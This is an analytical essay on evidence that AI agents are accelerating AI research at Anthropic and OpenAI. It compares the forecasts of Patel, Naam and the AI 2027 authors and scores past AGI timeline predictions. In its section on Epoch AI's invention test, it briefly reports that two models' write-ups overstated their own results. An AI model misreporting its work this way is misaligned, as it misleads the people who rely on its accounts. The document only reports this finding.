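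Under some assumptions, code output gives a lower bound on how much coding agents have raised researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, calculated that eight times as much code of equal quality would imply that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption of equal quality is generous.

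Anthropic's safety rules also set a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

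Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic withheld the analysis behind that finding, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

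METR's finding still deserves some weight because it went against the expectations of people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Explanations that need no loop

A pseudonymous writer on language models, nostalgebraist, proposed a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), which is that Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's progress shows no such change in 2024, but it sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once. If a new feedback loop had added to the earlier gain, one might expect the leading models as a group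 to be improving four times as fast as before o1, and they are not.

This explanation accounts well for Epoch AI's straight line. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgment that AI caused most of the current acceleration, but Anthropic removed METR's reasons for that judgment.

Another possibility is a single jump combined with a smaller acceleration. A reader of METR's chart fitted the same data with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at about 1.6 times the earlier rate (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). METR's unreleased models continue the steeper climb, which makes a jump alone less likely, but they do not distinguish a steady doubling from a jump followed by a milder rise.

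Even if AI did cause the whole acceleration, the loop might not sustain itself. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and a lab's methods have just doubled in efficiency in 12 months. Agents then suddenly make research ten times as fast. The next doubling needs four times as much research but takes only 4.8 months. The two after that take 9.6 and 19.2 months, so progress soon becomes slower than it was before agents arrived. If *r* is 2 instead, the first three doublings after agents arrive take 1.7, 1.2 and 0.8 months. In both cases, the first measurement after agents arrive shows a large acceleration. METR's estimate comes from roughly the first year of heavy use, so it can be evidence that AI has sped up research, but it is weak evidence about *r*.

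### How much research agents do

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The success rates are more informative than running time, because an agent can spend a night on something useless.

OpenAI had an AI system sort the tasks that researchers gave to agents by how long a person would need, and judge whether the agents succeeded where it could find the outcome. The company's follow-up of 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring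 training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing code for running models.

Doubling the success rate in seven months is rapid progress, and the true improvement may be larger, since researchers probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve. But these figures also show that the agents are still far from working alone. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition allows for human direction, and in the preceding six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

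*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. If these are shares of working time, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast even if Claude's part took no time at all. Any larger speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with the other 74%. But if the share kept rising at a similar rate, each further percentage point would soon speed up research much more.

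### Whether models can invent the methods

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI directly tested whether models can invent better ways to train models, rather than just help people carry out their ideas. It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior knowledge of the method, so their results are weak evidence that models can invent one.

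In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These are small samples, and stronger models have come out since. But the results fit METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". At Anthropic, people choose the ideas and agents help to test them. A lab can double its pace that way, but further gains depend on how fast people can come up with ideas worth testing.

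### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks invention will be less of an obstacle than it looks. Until mid-2026 he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. He changed his mind largely because of AI's results in mathematics, and in November he argued that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does.

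He accepts Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask profound questions, but AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours without that ability. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, so they may find such a result disappointing if it brings no new insight. An AI lab mostly wants to know whether a change makes its models better or cheaper to train, and it can use a method that works for reasons nobody understands. Patel argues that the field has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. Working through thousands of narrow questions would therefore be extremely valuable in AI research.

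Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, which researchers published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already noticed the advantages of attention, one of the transformer's main ingredients, which lets a model relate each word directly to others far away in the text. Patel thinks a system with enormous patience and knowledge of every neighbouring field would be good at finding such combinations of existing ideas.

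The example benefits from hindsight. Someone who knows the answer can see which of the ideas available in 2015 belonged together, but a researcher at the time also had hundreds of combinations that would have failed. Epoch AI's test put models closer to that researcher's position, and they did badly. But Claude Mythos 5.2 did very well at the NanoGPT Speedrun in METR's tests, and speeding up the training of a small model is the kind of narrow, measurable research problem Patel has in mind. His argument probably holds for improvements that a quick test can confirm, and AI labs have many of those to find.

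### Naam's case against an explosion

In September, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made the opposing case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to be very fast compared with other technologies. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also thinks he could easily be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

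Naam's estimate implies an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, if what he calls the strength of the feedback is roughly the same as *r*. When a lab's staff and chips grow steadily, feedback multiplies the long-run pace of progress by 1 ÷ (1 − *r*), so feedback this weak would raise the pace by 11% to 25%. An *r* of 0.5 would double it, and an *r* of 0.9 would multiply it by ten.

Naam argues that the straight line on Epoch AI's chart required rapidly growing amounts of compute and research, because each improvement was harder to find than the last. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to maintain the present pace. On his account, if the line stays straight while agents do more and more work, they may still be contributing a great deal, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty.

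Naam (2026) also argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons on METR's kind of task with success rates on actual work at OpenAI and Google. Extending METR's trend with the help of Epoch AI's index gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, at an 80% success rate. Naam's central estimates for real work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark horizon is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively.

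The size of this gap depends a lot on the 80% standard. Some tasks at a real company are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete as written. If that is true of 15% of tasks, a model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection. The gap is smaller with a 50% standard, because OpenAI's agents came close to that on tasks of two to four hours. That is still well below the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so Naam's main point holds, though his largest ratios exaggerate the gap.

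Naam says much less about Anthropic, because it has not published comparable figures. He wrote his September essay before METR's assessment came out. In November he criticised Anthropic for withholding the evidence and called for all labs to publish as much as OpenAI does.

### Compute, diminishing returns and judgment

METR found a one-time doubling, which fits both a weak loop and a strong one, so it can't settle whether Patel or Naam is right about what happens next. The compute needed for experiments is probably the hardest problem for Patel's comparison. A computer can check a Lean proof cheaply, but testing an idea for training a large model may take a run that costs millions of dollars, and the result may still be ambiguous. If labour and chips matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a hundred times as many AI researchers would make research only ten times as fast.

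That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Smarter researchers waste fewer experiments, so agents with good judgment would get more out of the same chips. But at some point a lab may have so many ideas waiting to be tested that more labour adds almost nothing. Nobody outside the labs has the data to say how close the labs are to that point.

They also differ over diminishing returns. Naam thinks ideas keep getting harder to find, while Patel thinks many easy improvements remain because people have been too few or too slow to make them. Both may be right at different times. If agents work through the easy improvements within a year, *r* could be above 1 during that year and well below it afterwards. Progress would then rise sharply and level off. Models could still improve a lot before that happens if there are enough easy improvements.

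Research judgment affects how much of the work agents can take over. People will limit the pace as long as they have to choose the experiments and notice misleading results. Epoch AI's tests suggest that models remain poor at both. Repeating the invention test on each new generation of models would show whether this is changing. The testers would need a new unpublished method each time, because a model that had read about the method wouldn't have to invent it.

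### The measurement that would decide

We could decide between Patel and Naam with a record of how quickly a lab's methods improve over several generations of models, and how much AI labour and experiment compute the lab used. The lab would pick a fixed level of performance and measure how much compute it needs to reach that level as its methods change. This avoids the main weakness of the AECI, where a straight line may partly reflect the way the scale works. It also separates better methods from bigger training runs.

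Suppose a lab's methods used to double in efficiency every six months and, with AI agents, now double every two months. If its chips and staff keep growing only at the usual rate, a strong feedback loop should shorten the doubling time to one month and then less. With a weak loop, the doubling time should lengthen again, or at best hold steady while the amount of AI labour multiplies. One short doubling time would not be enough to show a strong loop, since a single good idea or catching up with a rival could also produce it. Measuring efficiency at fixed dates would also help. Epoch AI warns that some ways of counting make progress look faster than it is when companies release models more often.

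Labs already have some of this information. OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates and usage, but these measure the work put into research more than the resulting improvement. Anthropic has estimates of its algorithmic progress, which METR's team saw, but Anthropic removed them and other evidence from the public report.

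## The timelines proposed and how they have fared

No lab has published a record that could settle the argument between Patel and Naam, but people have still predicted dates for AGI. Nearly all of those dates are in the future. The forecasts that have come due are mostly narrower ones about test scores, revenue and mathematics, and most of them were too conservative.

### The main forecasts

Benjamin Todd's guide for 80,000 Hours, *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (March 2025, since extended to October 2026), collects many of the company leaders' statements. Todd cites the table's survey of AI researchers in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The Korean-language article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, and for the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich.

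| Who | Stated | Forecast | By when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Sept 2024 | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | Roughly 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| Altman | Jan 2025 | "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | No date | Nobody can score it |
| Altman | July 2026 | "We are, like, in the singularity now" | Already | He gave no test |
| Dario Amodei | Jan 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 | Not yet; 2026 is nearly over |
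| Amodei | Jan 2026 | AI better than humans at essentially everything, if the trend continues | "A few years" | Open |
| Demis Hassabis | Jan 2025 | AGI | 2028 to 2030 | Open; in October 2026 he said two to three years |
| Shane Legg | Nov 2026 | 65% chance of minimal AGI | Before 2028 | Open |
| OpenAI | Sept 2026 | An automated AI researcher (a goal) | March 2028 | Open |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Late 2025 | Only a 6% chance of Anthropic's "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Looks right so far |
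| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | 2030, perhaps 2027 | Open |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors | Nov 2026 | AI that can replace a lab's human researchers | Likely in 2027 | Open |
| LEAP panel | Spring 2026 | AGI, by a definition given below | Median 2050 | Open |
| *State of AI Report* | Oct 2026 | "AGI 2027" | 2027 | Open, with no definition |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | Dec 2024 | AI solves an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median about 2054 | Happened in September 2026 |

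Altman's "few thousand days", from his essay *The Intelligence Age*, covers a wide range of dates. Two thousand days after the essay falls in March 2030 and four thousand in September 2035. About 800 days had passed by early December 2026. His two later statements are even harder to check, because someone can know how to build AGI and still take 20 years to do it.

Amodei is easier to hold to his dates. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for predicting anything at all, but wished it had also named milestones along the way. He gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true, which will probably look good in a few months. But a single failed prediction would hardly show that 6% was a better estimate than 30%, since the first implies a 94% chance of failure and the second 70%.

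OpenAI set an intermediate milestone, a research "intern," which it says it reached in September, but that is the company's own assessment.

### What the dates are dates for

Some of the spread in the table comes from different definitions of AGI. Legg's 65%, which Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), is for minimal AGI, a much lower bar than the one Hassabis sets, so the two DeepMind founders could agree entirely about the technology and still give dates years apart.

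The AI Futures Project, the group that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to, avoids the word where it can and forecasts three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
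- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

A forecast date can depend more on the milestone than on the forecaster. At the start of 2026, Lifland's median (the date by which he thought the chance was 50%) was early 2032 for the first milestone, coding, and January 2035 for the third, AGI. Kokotajlo's medians were late 2029 and December 2030. Comparing Lifland's date for coding with Kokotajlo's for AGI would make them seem to nearly agree, although their AGI dates were four years apart.

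The forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress, as well as about how to define AGI. LEAP's AGI has to beat the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Apart from the cost limit, that is easier to achieve than Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Yet the LEAP panel's median is 2050, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors now give the harder milestone a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The panel answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes result and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its median may have moved since, but it would have to move a very long way to close the gap.

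The *State of AI Report* scores its own past predictions, which is a good habit. According to Lee, Benaich judged two of last year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong, and holds that a prediction with several conditions is right only if all of them are met. "AGI 2027" states no conditions, so he will have to choose a definition of AGI after the fact.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known dated forecast and the one newspapers have most often misreported. It tells a detailed story about a fictional company that automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Many readers mistakenly thought they expected AGI in 2027.

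The most likely year for AGI and the median year can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% over the decades after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance first passes 50%.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The authors added a note about this to the scenario that November.

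The confusion got worse a month later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and several newspapers reported that the group had greatly lengthened its timelines. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, these reports exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with a new median or with the new model's output. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

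The clarification also gives both men's medians for AGI, defined as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, as far back as the group could find. The April 2026 figures below follow from the group's statement that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
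| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* appears | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between publication and January 2026 (counting a bare year as its midpoint, as the group does), and Lifland's by about three and a half, partly because the group had corrected and rebuilt its forecasting model. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians for an Automated Coder earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This change had more to do with events, and the update cites faster growth in METR's time horizons and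 the strength of Claude Opus 4.6.

In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster, apparently Greenblatt, first placed himself between the two men. After checking his numbers, he said he was close to Lifland but expected coding automation somewhat earlier and top-expert AI somewhat later. He added that his views were not very stable.

### How closely events have followed the scenario

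In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their AI 2027 scenario with actual events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 21 months after publication would happen after 32 months, and the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace.

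This average includes large misses in both directions. The scenario had the biggest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It also had China bringing its AI companies into a national effort by mid-2026, which the authors think did not happen because they would have heard about it. Their largest error was on public attention to AI, which had not grown according to the survey they chose. The scenario's leading model took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, at least 40 times more than most of the Claude models of 2026. The authors were roughly right about abilities but greatly overestimated the compute needed, which suggests that they underestimated how quickly methods would improve.

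A critic at Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, complained that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. Progress on the measure most central to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, had run at only 17% of the predicted pace. One of the scenario's authors replied that the 17% was an educated guess, and that it was low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

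Nine months later, the same kind of measure had reversed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's assessment that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August, Kokotajlo thought a Superhuman AI Researcher had a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now think one will probably arrive in 2027.

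This is a very large change to base mostly on one report, especially since Anthropic removed much of the report's evidence. The group tried several methods, and most of the resulting dates fall between early 2027 and mid-2028, but the methods are not independent. Several start from METR's estimate, and others extrapolate from Anthropic's own figures on how much its staff gain from AI or how much work they hand over to it. All of them depend on the recent acceleration continuing, but METR's figure is equally consistent with a single speed-up.

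The group's August forecast is another reason for caution. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident then because three methods, using time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue, gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. Lifland wrote that 2030, his old median for a similar milestone, looked more accurate than the late 2028 date from their earlier model. Within three months both had moved to 2027 for a more demanding milestone. The group says it published the new forecast in a hurry and may have made errors.

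The two men's views also do not seem to be converging as the dates approach. A reader pointed this out in a comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), when Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI was less than two and a half years away, and one of the authors agreed it was worrying. Since August the forecasts have also been conditional on development going as fast as is technically possible. If governments or labs slow it down, a missed date will not show that the authors were wrong.

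### Scaling forecasts and research forecasts

Amodei's January 2026 statement is a forecast from scaling, because it begins with "if the exponential continues". Todd's guide for 80,000 Hours similarly extends METR's time horizons to month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year ones a year or two later. Todd expects an AI that can do most remote jobs by the early 2030s and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. The basic extrapolation does not depend on automated research, which could bring AGI sooner.

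Todd argues that spending on chips and researchers cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030, so by then either AI will be good enough to sustain its own progress or progress will slow. Anyone who expects the current trend to reach AGI in 2040 would need another reason to think it will last that long.

Patel and the AI Futures Project base their timelines on automated research. Until mid-2026, Patel expected a much longer wait, but he now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, and reach top-expert ability in every field soon afterwards. OpenAI's March 2028 goal covers only the first of these steps.

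The next year should help show which of the two kinds of forecast is more accurate. If Epoch AI's index keeps rising by about 14 points a year, the forecasts based on scaling will be on track. Forecasts of automated researchers in 2027 will look less likely, because they require the index to start rising faster soon.

### Todd's scoring

In October 2026, Todd went back over 18 months of forecasts, including formal ones he had made as a member of the LEAP panel.

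| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
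| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most of the panel did, but his forecast was still far too slow, as he had not expected a score of 97% until 2030. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace most, while AI experts came closer but were also too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18. He may have been too optimistic himself about revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

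Almost no one predicted what happened in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were off by nearly 30 years. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict rapid progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd attributes his wrong forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since o1 would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so scores on a test can stay very low for a year and approach the maximum the next.

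The first mistake makes the scorecard weaker evidence. Most of these forecasts depended on whether the new trend would continue, so their misses are closer to one surprise than to several independent ones. Todd also scored outcomes that people can measure. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

### Whether AGI is always a few years away

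People often complain that AGI has been "two to three years away" for several years. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) makes a version of this complaint, saying that AI isn't vaporware but that "the A.I. future ABSOLUTELY is". He objects to the industry using one word for spam filters, the best current models and systems that do not exist, because the success of the first two makes the third seem more credible.

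Converting each "in so many years" forecast to a calendar date shows whether the predicted date is receding. Someone who says "three years" every January moves the date back by a year each time. Hassabis's date has moved much less since January 2025, when he said three to five years, with a midpoint of January 2029. In October 2026 he said two to three, with a midpoint of about April 2029, so the midpoint slipped by three months over 21 months. In autumn 2024 he had said ten years at the soonest, so over the whole period his date came closer.

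The complaint applies more strongly to others. Kokotajlo's median moved more than three years later between January 2025 and January 2026, and nearly half the period covered by Amodei's "2026 or 2027" has passed. His later estimate of "a few years" is so vague that the date could keep moving later without anyone noticing. But 80,000 Hours found that every group of experts it reviewed had sharply shortened its estimates over the past few years, and Lifland's median moved from 2060 to the early 2030s.

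Todd's results contradict the broader charge that people who expect rapid progress are always disappointed. On tests, revenue and mathematics, they more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. Karpf could accept all of this. The same people's forecasts of AGI have not come true, and their success in forecasting that AI would do well at mathematics does not change that.

### From a benchmark to a date

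Some groups have predicted benchmark scores well. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which covers simple computer tasks. Even a forecaster who predicted every score correctly would also have to assume what score counts as AGI before putting a date on it.

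By Todd's figures, the best models in September 2026 could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. If that length doubles every four months, someone who thinks AGI requires doing month-long tasks reliably (about 167 working hours) would expect it in August 2028, while someone who thinks it requires doing tasks that take a person ten years would expect it at the end of 2030. Both would make the same predictions for next year's results, so those results cannot show which of them is right about AGI.

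Kokotajlo made this kind of change in April 2026. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that alone brings the date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project has since conceded that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough, so it now also uses coding speed-ups and revenue.

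The type of task matters just as much. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that time horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are inexpensive and easy to check than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thought they were a third to a half as long as on METR's. By these estimates, the same model's time horizon varies by a factor of 40 to 60 with the type of task, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at a four-month doubling time.
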